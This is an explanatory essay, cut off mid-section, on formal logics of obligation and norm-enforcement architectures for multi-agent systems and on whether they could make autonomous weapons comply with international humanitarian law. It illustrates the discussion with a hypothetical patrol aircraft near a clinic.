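# Formal representation of values and norms in multi-agent systems and their use in autonomous weapons

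## Agents, norms, values and the law on attacks

A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents or robots that act in a shared environment under rules written in a form that software can process. Work on such systems goes back at least to the early 1990s and draws on legal theory, sociology and deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Most of it concerns civilian uses, such as electronic marketplaces and access to shared computing resources. But some researchers have applied the same methods to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, hoping that software able to reason about the law of war could make such weapons comply with it.

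The law of war is much harder to express in a formal language than the rules of fair dealing in an auction. This law, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), consists of treaties and customs that states made for human commanders, and much of it depends on words like "feasible" and "excessive".

### Agents in a shared world

An agent is a program or robot that acts on its own in some environment. Textbook definitions usually require four properties, which Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) set out in *Contemporary Agent Technology*. An agent is autonomous, meaning it runs without direct human intervention and controls its own actions and internal state. It also reacts in good time to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and can interact with other agents or people through a common language. A thermostat reacts to changes, but it does not meet the definition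 because it cannot take the initiative or interact in this way.

The best-known classic design describes an agent through its beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are its information about the world, desires are its objectives, and intentions are the objectives it has committed to, usually in the form of plans. Beliefs may be incomplete or false, and an agent that applies a correct rule to a false belief will do the wrong thing.

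A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share an environment and make their own choices, such as trading programs on an exchange or uncrewed aircraft searching the same valley. People can also be agents in such a system. Independent choices can make the whole system inefficient. For example, aircraft that each pick the best search route for themselves may all end up over the same ridge. A central controller would prevent this, but only by taking away the agents' autonomy. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the problem as how to make the whole system efficient while respecting each agent's autonomy.

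Sociologists had long studied the same puzzle, the relation between what individuals do and what happens to their society, which they call the micro-macro link. Human societies manage without a central controller for most purposes because their members share norms. Designers of multi-agent systems borrowed the idea of shared norms.

### Rules that an agent can break

Multi-agent systems researchers took from law the idea of a rule that still holds after someone has broken it. Engineers traditionally specify a system by describing how it will behave, and they leave out illegal behaviour. In a lending library, for example, the statement "borrowers return books within three weeks" becomes false as soon as one reader keeps a novel for a month, and the specification doesn't cover what happens next. "Borrowers ought to return books within three weeks" remains true, and the designer can add a response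 to late returns, such as a reminder or a fine. Boella and colleagues accordingly treat norms as soft constraints, which agents can violate, so the system needs a way to detect violations and respond to them.

They also point out that a plain constraint cannot express a permission well. Another kind of norm creates a category instead of regulating conduct, for example by making a certain piece of paper count as money or a certain building count as a military objective. IHL contains rules of all these kinds, so a language that can express only prohibitions will miss part of it.

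In the definition Boella and colleagues settle on, a normative multi-agent system represents norms explicitly, lets agents decide whether to follow them, and specifies how far agents may change them. Both freedoms are hard to extend to weapons. A weapon should not be able to change the law of war. Letting it decide whether to follow that law is also a problem, because no later sanction can make good a strike on a hospital in the way a fine can make good an overdue library book. Anyone who applies norms to weapons therefore has to decide which ones the machine should be unable to break.

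"Norm" has a second meaning in this field. A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that a group maintains by rewarding those who conform and penalising those who do not, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In simulations, researchers commonly declare that a norm has emerged once a preset share of the population has adopted it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) reports thresholds ranging from 35 to 100 per cent. Anagnou and Salge also argue that the usual definition suits agents whose inner workings the experimenter designed, but is a poor fit for agents built on large language models, because their mechanism may be unknown. The rules of IHL are norms in the written sense, and they bind an army even if every other army ignores them. From here on, "norm" means a rule stating what an agent must, may or must not do under given conditions.

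The newest agents mostly lack formal versions of such rules. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) compares current language-model agents with the older research tradition and marks norms, institutions and roles as not modelled in the current agents. This is slightly overstated, since Anagnou and Salge cite several projects that build explicit norms into language-model agents. More often, developers write the rules as ordinary sentences in the model's instructions.

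### Norms and values

A value is a general standard, such as civilian safety, for judging actions or states of the world as better or worse. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes values from norms on the grounds that norms apply to the society of agents as a whole, while values belong to the individual agent. An artificial agent has the values that a human designer put there. Two agents under the same norms can therefore hold different values, or hold the same value and understand it differently.

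Values also need translating into specific goals before a machine can use them, and the same value calls for different goals in different settings. Montes and colleagues give the example of gender equality, which means equal pay and equal chances of promotion in a workplace, and an even split of the chores in a household. "Civilian safety" would need translating too. For a weapon, it might be reduced to an estimate of how many people stand within a certain distance of the target, and someone has to choose that distance.

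Their account connects values to norms through outcomes. A lower speed limit is a norm, and if it leads to fewer deaths, it is aligned with the value of safety. On this view, a norm is moral only through its effects on the society that adopts it. The account is a proposal for how to build agents, not a report on a working system, and its philosophical part is open to dispute. Many lawyers would say that the ban on attacking civilians does not depend on a calculation of what the ban achieves. The distinction between norms and values is still useful, because a norm typically gives a yes or a no while a value comes in degrees, and some of the hardest rules in IHL look like norms but require whoever applies them to weigh values.

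### Autonomous weapon systems

States have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon system, as Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) note in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. But the definitions in common use are very similar. Under them, an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

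*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an October 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the system on, its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflections. Its software compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised description of a kind of target, and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. None of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine meets the definition, and its target profile is little more than weight on a plate. An aircraft that steers itself does not meet the definition if a human picks the target, and neither does software that only recommends targets to an officer.

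The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy mounts on its ships as a last defence against incoming missiles, is a more elaborate system already in service. According to the Navy, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. Militaries have used such defensive weapons for years, generally with an operator watching who can call off an attack. Most autonomous weapons so far have been used where there are no civilians, against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC sees their use expanding to more kinds of targets and places.

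A formal version of the law would be of little use aboard Phalanx. An anti-ship missile closing on a destroyer at great speed raises few questions of legal status, and choosing the right profile settles most of them in advance. Coded norms become interesting and difficult when the target could be a truck, possibly in a town. A weapon used in those conditions may also begin to resemble an agent in the textbook sense, with goals and several ways of pursuing them, whereas a mine only reacts.

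### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules researchers most often try to encode come from Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 counts any violent act against the enemy as an attack, even in self-defence, so the rules on attacks also apply to a purely defensive gun. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, but the core rules below are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

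Under the principle of **distinction** in Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank nearly always meets this test, while a hotel meets it when troops are living there and may stop meeting it once they leave. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)). Soldiers gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them unable to defend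 themselves, provided that they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape (Article 41). If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship.

**Proportionality** appears in Article 51(5)(b) and again, as an instruction to planners, in Article 57(2)(a)(iii). An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker could expect it to cause harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military ...". The two quantities appear throughout the technical literature as incidental harm (IH) and military advantage (MA). Both are forecasts. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad result does not by itself prove a violation. The Protocol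 provides no unit for either quantity and no ratio at which harm becomes excessive.

**Precautions** take up most of Article 57. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must call off or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. These duties apply in addition to proportionality, so a strike whose expected harm is not excessive can still be unlawful if the attacker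 could have reduced the harm by using a smaller weapon that was available and adequate, or by waiting ten minutes.

The law on attacks binds people. Bruun and colleagues gathered 27 legal experts in Stockholm in November 2022, and all of them supported the view that autonomous weapons may supplement but not replace human decisions on the use of force. States broadly accept that commanders can rely on autonomous functions for part of the work but disagree about how much. The ICRC takes the strict view that, because nobody intervenes between activation and strike, the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. If that is right, a rule coded into a weapon is at best one means by which a commander complies with the law.

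### Rules of engagement

Soldiers in the field usually work from rules of engagement rather than the text of a treaty. These are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a particular mission. A government or a commander issues them, often in secret, and can change them quickly. They reflect law and also policy aims, such as avoiding escalation or respecting an ally's sensitivities. They are often more restrictive than the law but cannot be more permissive, since no order makes an unlawful attack lawful. For example, they might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a medical building unless a senior officer approves it, though IHL sets no such distance.

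Such an order looks much easier to program than Article 57 because it contains a number, a category of building and a named authority. But a weapon that obeyed it perfectly could still break the law at 600 metres, so software that encodes both kinds of rule needs a way to keep the changeable orders subordinate to the fixed legal rules.

### A launcher near a clinic

Suppose an uncrewed patrol aircraft that can select and attack targets without human approval detects a vehicle 80 metres from a working clinic. Its software classifies the vehicle as an enemy rocket launcher. The aircraft carries a small guided missile and a heavier bomb. It could fire at once, wait a few minutes to see whether the launcher drives off towards open fields, or follow it for longer and risk losing it. Meanwhile, the launcher may fire its rockets, and people are walking in and out of the clinic.

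If the vehicle is a launcher, it is a military objective by its nature, and distinction is easy to apply. But that identification rests on a sensor reading. The choice of weapon and timing falls under precautions, and comparing the options requires an estimate of the harm from each. The Protocol leaves it to the people who plan or decide upon the attack to judge whether the remaining harm would be excessive, and in this case they may have made their last decision an hour earlier, when they switched the aircraft on. Whether a coded rule can govern this attack therefore depends on what someone has written down, what the aircraft can sense, and who judges.

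## Logics of obligation, permission and prohibition

A programmer can write the order "Do not fire" as one line of code. It is harder to work out what the patrol aircraft should do when it has several orders and has already broken one of them, or when two of them conflict. Deontic logic studies what follows from a set of rules in such cases. According to McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction*, the field began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, and Georg Henrik von Wright essentially founded it with a paper in 1951.

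### Operators and ideal worlds

The textbook system, standard deontic logic, adds an operator O to ordinary propositional logic. Op means "it ought to be the case that p". Two more operators follow from it:

- Pp, "p is permitted", means ¬O¬p: it is not the case that p ought to be false.
- Fp, "p is forbidden", means O¬p: p ought to be false.

Logicians explain these operators through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything that ought to happen in them does. Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. So O¬fire means that the aircraft holds its fire in every ideal world.

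Three principles govern O. Every logical truth is obligatory. If O(p → q) and Op are both true, then so is Oq (axiom K). Obligations cannot conflict, so ¬(Op ∧ O¬p) always holds (axiom D). In terms of worlds, axiom D is the assumption that at least one ideal world exists.

Pp ("p is permitted") is true when p is not forbidden, but a program's failure to derive a ban from its rules does not prove Pp, since the rules may not cover the case. Software that permits every act it cannot prove forbidden relies on an extra rule. For a weapon, the opposite default, forbidding every act it cannot prove permitted, would be safer.

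### Chisholm's contradiction

A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once another obligation has been violated. Armed forces need such rules, because a soldier who has broken one rule is still bound by the others. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found that standard deontic logic cannot express them properly. His example was about a man who ought to help his neighbours, but the patrol aircraft can illustrate the same problem.

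Suppose the aircraft has orders not to fire so close to the clinic. If it doesn't fire, it should not broadcast a warning either, since a false alarm would empty the clinic for nothing. If it does fire, it should warn the people there. Through a fault or a bad decision, the aircraft has committed itself to firing, with just enough time left for a warning. In ordinary English these four statements are consistent. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction:

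1. O¬fire (the order)
2. O(¬fire → ¬warn) (no false alarms)
3. fire → O warn (the contrary-to-duty rule)
4. fire (the fact)
5. O¬fire → O¬warn (from line 2, by axiom K)
6. O¬warn (from lines 1 and 5)
7. O warn (from lines 3 and 4)
8. O warn ∧ O¬warn (from lines 6 and 7), which contradicts axiom D

The two conditional rules differ in form, since O stands outside the brackets in line 2 and inside the conditional in line 3. Giving them the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains with an example about a broken promise. If line 3 becomes O(fire → warn), it follows from O¬fire alone. Worse, O¬fire also implies O(fire → p) for every p, including "the aircraft uses its heavier bomb". If line 2 becomes ¬fire → O¬warn, it follows merely from the fact that the aircraft fires.

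Dropping axiom D doesn't help much either, because the logic still yields O(¬fire ∧ warn), an obligation to hold fire and to warn the clinic about the strike. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity.

### Two orders that conflict

Obligations can conflict even when none has been violated. Suppose the mission order is to destroy every launcher found, while the rules of engagement forbid firing near a clinic. If the aircraft finds a launcher near a clinic, it is obliged both to fire (O fire) and not to fire (O¬fire). Axiom D makes this a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

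Without axiom D, the collapse takes two more steps. The formula fire → (¬fire → r) is a logical truth whatever r stands for, so it is obligatory. Applying axiom K twice, once with each order, gives Or. Since r could be "the clinic is hit" or "the clinic is not hit", every act is both obligatory and forbidden. In possible-worlds terms, this happens because no world satisfies both orders, so there are no ideal worlds and any claim about all of them is trivially true.

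The practical danger for a weapon is that its software can keep running when the same attack is both forbidden and obligatory. A program that checks whether the attack is forbidden will hold fire, while one that checks whether it is obligatory may fire.

### Ranking the worlds

One popular repair replaces O with a two-place, or dyadic, operator O(q/p), which means "q is obligatory given p". The logic ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into ideal and non-ideal. On the usual reading, given in *LEGO-like Small Model Constructions for Åqvist's Logics* (Rozplokhas, 2024), O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds.

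The patrol example then has a consistent model. Rank the four possible combinations as follows, best first:

1. The aircraft neither fires nor warns.
2. It warns but does not fire.
3. It fires and warns.
4. It fires without warning.

The order not to fire holds because the aircraft doesn't fire in the best world overall. The other two rules hold because the best world where it doesn't fire has no warning, and the best world where it fires has one. All three rules remain true when the aircraft fires. The logic can express what is best once the order has been broken, which standard deontic logic cannot do.

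This leaves open which obligation should guide the aircraft. The unconditional O(¬warn) and the conditional O(warn/fire) are both true, so the software needs another principle to decide when a condition is fixed enough to act on. José Carmo and Andrew Jones tried to supply one by distinguishing ideal from actual obligations. In their system, an agent that has decided to break its promise has an actual obligation to apologise, while the obligation to keep the promise becomes merely ideal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody should be able to escape a duty just by deciding to violate it. The objection seems even stronger for a weapon, whose "decision" may be a variable that another part of the program can still change.

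Such repairs can also create new paradoxes. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found one in the version Carmo and Jones published in 2022. In the example, a student ought to get an A if the grade is A or B, and ought to get a C if the grade is C or D. The axioms then imply that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is still possible.

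The same argument applies to the aircraft. Suppose its options, from best to worst, are to hold fire, use the small missile, drop the bomb with a warning, or drop the bomb without one. Between the first two options it ought to hold fire, and between the two bombings it ought to warn. So in both pairs it ought to "hold fire or bomb with a warning", and the axioms extend this obligation to all four options together. An obligation survives as long as it can still be met, so if holding fire is no longer an option, the aircraft ought to bomb with a warning, even though using the small missile would be better. Kjos-Hanssen checked the result in the proof assistant Lean. Another theorem in the paper shows that the strongest version of the 1997 system can represent at most one forbidden world, which is far too few for any real body of law.

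### Exceptions and priorities

Military orders also have exceptions, which ranked worlds handle badly. Suppose the general order is O¬fire, with the exception O(fire/order), meaning that the aircraft must fire if the commander orders this particular strike. In the best worlds the aircraft doesn't fire. If the commander gave the order in one of those worlds, it would also be one of the best worlds with an order, and the aircraft would have to fire in it. So the commander gives no order in any of the best worlds, and the logic yields O¬order, which forbids the commander to order the strike.

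Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception. It comes from the philosopher John Horty, whose example is about eating asparagus with one's fingers. Some earlier systems avoid the fallacy, but only by removing the general order altogether, so they can't be used to check later whether the aircraft complied with that order.

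Defeasible logics handle exceptions by treating rules as defaults and letting a reasoner withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. The rule "do not fire near a clinic" automatically applies in the rain too, unless a more specific or higher-ranking rule overrides it. Rankings are attractive for weapons because the designer can place the law of war above the rules of engagement, and both above the mission order.

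Exceptions can be difficult to tell from violations. The rule "if you fire, fire the small missile" conflicts with "do not fire" and applies under a more specific condition, so a program that lets specific rules override general ones would treat it as an exception. The aircraft could then make its own shot acceptable by firing. Parent prevents this by letting a specific rule override a general one only if the specific rule's condition is compatible with obeying the general rule. A commander's order can create an exception because it is compatible with holding fire. The missile rule cannot, because its condition is firing itself, so it only limits the damage after a violation. Logicians call this problem the gentle murder paradox, after a rule that anyone who kills should kill gently.

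Parent's own system ranks worlds by how good they are and, separately, by how normal they are. It assesses an obligation only in the most normal worlds where its condition holds. If the programmer adds "normally, the commander does not order such strikes", the general order remains in force, the exception still applies, and the rules do not imply a prohibition on the commander. But somebody has to write the statements about what is normal. Parent's proof that an overridden order remains in force assumes that its exceptions are abnormal. That assumption would be false in a campaign where commanders order such strikes every day.

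The system also allows unresolved conflicts without making everything obligatory. To do this, it drops a principle that seems harmless: if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they ought to do both.

### Norms as pairs

Input/output logic starts from a different idea. An order is neither true nor false, so perhaps a logic should not treat it as a statement at all. A norm in this system is simply a pair (condition, obligation). The program takes the facts as input, finds the norms whose conditions they satisfy, and returns the obligations as output. Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, describes the method and a working program for it called rio, and demonstrates it on Chisholm's original example. The patrol example has exactly the same form. Its norms are:

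- (always, ¬fire)
- (¬fire, ¬warn)
- (fire, warn)

The input is the single fact "fire". In the simplest version of the logic, this fact triggers the first and last norms on the list, and the output is "do not fire" and "warn". That looks reasonable, but this version cannot chain norms. In a version that feeds its output back in as input, "do not fire" triggers "do not warn", which again contradicts "warn".

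Constrained input/output logic prevents this by requiring the output to be consistent with the facts. The program looks for the largest sets of norms that meet the requirement:

1. Any set containing (always, ¬fire) produces "do not fire", which is inconsistent with the fact that the aircraft fires. The program discards all such sets.
2. The other two norms together produce only "warn". The condition of (¬fire, ¬warn) is not met, so that norm stays idle.
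3. "Warn" is consistent with "fire", and no larger set qualifies. The final output is "warn".

If the input is "¬fire" instead, all three norms are consistent, and the output is "do not fire" and "do not warn". In both cases, the output is what an officer would expect.

As a side effect, the order not to fire drops out of the output once the aircraft fires, although the order is still in force and the aircraft is violating it. A designer who wants a record of the violation needs a separate mechanism. The 2025 paper *A logic for default deontic reasoning* likewise requires obligations to be consistent with the facts in contrary-to-duty cases. The programmer must therefore be strict about what counts as a fact. If the targeting software enters "fire" as a fact when it has only planned a shot, the logic will drop the prohibition from its output while the aircraft can still obey it.

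Conflicting orders no longer cause a collapse. Given (always, fire) and (always, ¬fire), Steen's program finds two largest consistent sets, each containing one order. A "credulous" reasoner returns the obligations from both sets, while a "skeptical" one returns only those the sets share, which here leaves no instruction about firing. Neither result determines whether the aircraft should fire, so the designer has to rank the norms, and the program accepts such a ranking as part of its input.

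Steen also tried the program on a real legal dispute, the German constitutional court's refusal in 2020 to follow the European Court of Justice on a bond-buying programme. The nine norms in the model led to a contradiction without constraints, but with them the program found three consistent sets, one matching the European court's view and two matching the German court's. It separated the legal positions correctly but could not determine which court was right. In a dispute over whether a damaged truck is still a military objective, the program would presumably also list the positions clearly, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

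### Who must act

None of the formulas so far specifies whose duty it is to warn the clinic, which is a serious gap for a multi-agent system. O warn is true or false of the whole situation, which might include two aircraft, an operator and a commander.

STIT logics, named after the phrase "sees to it that", add an operator for each agent. [i]p means that agent i sees to it that p. *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013), which extends the idea to groups, defines this as i's choice guaranteeing p regardless of what the other agents choose. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) defines a stricter "deliberative" operator, which also requires that p was not already settled. If a missile is in flight and nobody can recall it, nobody sees to it in this stricter sense that the missile lands.

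Suppose the aircraft can engage or hold, and at the same moment an operator can veto or stay silent. The missile launches only if the aircraft engages and the operator stays silent. The aircraft alone does not see to it that the missile launches, because a veto would have stopped it. The operator alone does not either, but the two together do. Either one alone can see to it that there is no launch. Without the veto, the aircraft sees to the launch by itself. STIT can therefore express a difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons that O¬fire leaves out.

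Deontic versions of STIT logic add obligations for particular agents. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) treats an obligation as marking some of an agent's choices as the ones it should take, and applies automated proof search to three kinds of reasoning about these obligations. The logic assumes that agents choose independently, so every combination of their choices is possible. A commander who locks the trigger takes away the aircraft's choice to fire, so a modeller has to place the lock at an earlier moment than that choice.

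An older theory, by Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, combines "Shall" with an action operator "Do". Do(x, q) means that agent x sees to it that q. For any state of affairs q, an agent can bring about q, bring about its opposite, or remain passive. Listing which of these the agent may do gives seven possible normative positions:

| Position | May bring about q | May stay passive | May bring about not-q |
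|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 (must bring about q) | yes | no | no |
| 6 (must stay passive) | no | yes | no |
| 7 (must bring about not-q) | no | no | yes |

An eighth combination, in which the agent may do nothing at all, is logically impossible in this theory.

Let q be "the clinic is hit". The sentence "the aircraft may not hit the clinic" fits positions 4, 6 and 7, which are very different orders, so whoever writes the order has to pick one. Under position 4, the aircraft may protect the clinic from others or do nothing. Under position 6, it must neither hit the clinic nor protect it. Under position 7, it must make sure that the clinic is not hit, even by another aircraft.

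Kanger's theory assumes much less about "Do" than STIT does. In Kanger's theory, whatever an agent brings about is true, but the theory doesn't model how several agents' choices combine, so it can't analyse the operator's veto as STIT can. It also assumes that obligations never conflict, so it has the problem of contradictory orders.

*Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* (Odelstad and Boman, 2018) builds a design for multi-agent systems on these positions. Each norm is a pair, as in input/output logic, linking a descriptive condition (the ground) to a normative position (the consequence). The grounds form one algebra and the consequences form another. A programmer can combine grounds with "and", "or" and "not". Norms can then be derived from one another. For example, a norm that applies whenever a vehicle is near a clinic also applies when the vehicle is near a clinic at night. Under certain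 conditions, a short list of minimal norms determines the whole system, which makes the system easier to inspect and change.

The running example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected area of nine squares, and the norms limit how far two areas may overlap. On its turn, a robot lists its possible moves, removes those that would lead to a forbidden state, and takes the one it prefers from the rest. It therefore obeys the norms no matter how much waste it gives up by doing so.

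For the patrol aircraft, the same scheme would remove the unlawful attacks and then choose the most useful remaining act. But Odelstad and Boman deliberately kept their model simple. Robots move in turn, and every move has one known result, while a missile has a range of possible results. And if every available act breaks some norm, the basic model leaves no permitted act to choose, which is the situation contrary-to-duty rules are meant for.

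### The cost of computing an answer

A weapon has to reach its answer in time. For the propositional versions of these logics, the theoretical limits are well known:

| Logic | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Dyadic logics in Åqvist's family | coNP-complete |
| Input/output logic without constraints | coNP-complete |
| Constrained input/output logic | one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy |
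| STIT with one agent | NP-complete |
| STIT with two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |

NP-complete and coNP-complete problems are about as hard as deciding whether a formula of ordinary propositional logic can be true or must be true, respectively. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many large practical instances. Rozplokhas settled the last open case among the four dyadic logics named after Lennart Åqvist and showed how to use these solvers on such problems. Steen's program also uses one.

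Constrained input/output logic is harder because the program must also search for the largest consistent sets of norms. Nine norms have 512 subsets and 40 have about a trillion, although a good program doesn't need to try them all. For STIT, *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) proved that reasoning becomes NEXPTIME-complete when there is a second agent. Such problems provably require exponential time in the worst case, even on an ideal machine that can guess correctly. A full STIT reasoner therefore seems poorly suited to use aboard an aircraft, though it might still help to check a design beforehand.

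These figures are for the general problem, but a weapon with a few dozen fixed rules could probably compute many of its answers before take-off. More expressive languages need more computation. A rule about "every person within 100 metres" involves quantifiers, and first-order logic, which has them, is undecidable in general. A programmer can avoid this by listing a fixed number of people and objects, provided the sensors have found them all.

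Uncertainty is probably a bigger problem than speed. Every example above began with plain facts, such as "fire" or "the commander gave the order". *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) is a thesis on agents that learn under the supervision of such rules. Alcaraz credits deontic methods with transparency and deductive power, but finds that they often struggle in large, uncertain and continuous environments, where the consequences of an action are unclear. The airspace over the clinic is such an environment. A sensor might report a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher, and none of these logics determines whether 90 per cent is enough to enter "launcher" as a fact.

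## Norms as data, and how institutions and agents apply them

A formula such as O warn leaves out much of what a running system needs to know, including the deadline for the warning and what happens if nobody gives it. Programmers therefore store a norm as a record with several fields. Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021), in *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, list seven: the addressee, the type (obligation, permission or prohibition), the state that the norm regulates, the conditions that activate it and end it, and any rewards and punishments. The patrol aircraft's duty to warn the clinic if it is going to fire might look like this:

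| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Obligation |
| Addressee | The patrol aircraft |
| Activating condition | The aircraft has committed itself to a strike near the clinic |
| Content | The clinic has received a warning |
| Deadline | 10 seconds after activation |
| Expiry | Someone cancels the strike |
| Sanction | Grounding for inspection, unless the enemy jammed the radio |

Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, present a programming language, NPL(s), that can express the whole record in a few lines:

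```
norm n1: committed(strike) & near(strike, clinic)
   -> obligation(aircraft, not cancelled(strike),
                 warned(clinic), '10 seconds')
   if unfulfilled: sr1.

sanction-rule sr1: not jammed(radio)
   -> sanction(aircraft, grounding).
```

The norm is a template. Whenever its condition becomes true, the interpreter creates a fresh instance, so two strikes near the clinic produce two separate duties to warn. Each instance starts out active and then ends in one of three ways:

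- The clinic receives the warning within 10 seconds, and the instance becomes fulfilled.
- Someone cancels the strike first, and the instance becomes inactive. Nobody has violated anything.
- Ten seconds pass without a warning, and the instance becomes unfulfilled. The interpreter then checks the sanction rule and, if the radio was working, records that the aircraft is due for grounding.

The interpreter only records sanctions, and a person or mechanism outside the language must enforce them. In an example by Yan and colleagues, an agent named alice misses a three-second deadline, and the program records a fine of 20. A further norm multiplies the fine by ten and gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect it. If bob also fails, the program records that he should leave the system, and Yan and colleagues assume that the environment can remove him.

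### Facts that count as other facts

The word "clinic" in the record implies a legal status, which a camera can't measure. A camera can register a low building with a red cross on its roof. The philosopher John Searle called physical facts of this kind brute facts, and facts such as the building's legal status institutional facts. Constitutive norms connect the two, like the norms that make a piece of paper count as money. Alcaraz writes them as C(A, B | Y), meaning that A counts as B in context Y. For example, taking an item out of a shop without paying counts as stealing it, provided the person isn't the shop's manager.

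For a weapon, a raised white flag might count as surrender, and surrender as protection from attack:

- C(white flag raised, surrender | no hostile act and no attempt to escape)
- C(surrender, protected person)

A camera might detect the flag, which the two rules turn into the institutional fact "protected person". That fact then activates an ordinary prohibition on attack. The context Y contains much of the law, and here it repeats the two provisos of Article 41. Soldiers may also surrender by dropping their rifles and raising their hands, or by waving a shirt, and no list of brute facts will cover every clear expression of an intention to surrender.

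Alcaraz advises designers to avoid long chains of such rules and to have the software that reads the sensors produce as many ready-made facts as possible. This simplifies the rules but moves some of the judgement into the sensor software. In one of the thesis's examples, a parking place counts as near if it is at most 40 metres away and has at least ten free spaces. Anyone who reads that rule can object to the 40 metres, but if an image classifier directly outputs "surrendering", its threshold is much harder to find and dispute.

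### Blocking a violation or responding to it

Designers can apply a norm through regimentation, which makes the forbidden action impossible, or through enforcement, which leaves the action possible but detects violations and responds with a sanction or repair.

An electronic institution is a software platform through which agents must act, such as an online auction house. If the platform rejects bids from unregistered buyers, it regiments the rule that buyers must register. If it accepts a bid and later fines the buyer for not paying, it enforces the duty to pay. The original NPL, a language for programming organisations of agents, had a basic construct for each approach. A norm could end in "fail", which made the platform refuse the action that triggered it, or it could create an obligation. To prohibit something, a programmer either made it fail or obliged another agent to deal with it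 when it happened. Permission needed no construct because whatever the program didn't rule out was permitted.

Yan and colleagues demonstrate enforcement on the control system of a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt. One agent estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve, and a supervising agent checks the level in each finished bottle. If the valve agent's record becomes poor enough, the supervisor orders it to adjust its estimate. After three violations in a row, the valve has to clean itself. After five, the plant stops sending orders to that filling station and calls a human to repair it. These "sanctions" can work without hurting anyone because they correct a fault or take the faulty part out of service. The team wrote the software but left testing it in the real plant for later.

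Enforcement suits open systems, which agents built by strangers can join. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, points out that the operator of such a system cannot see inside the agents, so it cannot install a norm as one of their beliefs or goals. The platform has to enforce norms itself, and Criado Pacheco built an architecture called MaNEA to do this. But a platform can block only what passes through it, so an auction house can refuse a bid but can't make a seller post a parcel.

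Leaving violation possible also allows for cases the designer didn't foresee. An agent may have a good reason to break a rule, and the system can excuse it afterwards, as NPL(s) does when a sanction rule makes an exception for emergencies. Repeated violations can also be a sign that a norm needs changing, which would be harder to notice if the system blocked them all. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) suggests that an agent that keeps finding it rational to break a norm should ask for the norm to be changed.

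### How an agent settles its conflicts

If violation is possible, the agent needs some way to choose between its norms and its goals. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to the older design based on beliefs, desires and intentions. Each of the four components contains rules, and a priority order settles conflicts between their outputs. Suppose the patrol aircraft believes that a vehicle is a launcher and that it stands near a clinic. It also has two rules:

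- Obligation: if the target is near a clinic, hold fire.
- Desire: if the target is a launcher, fire.

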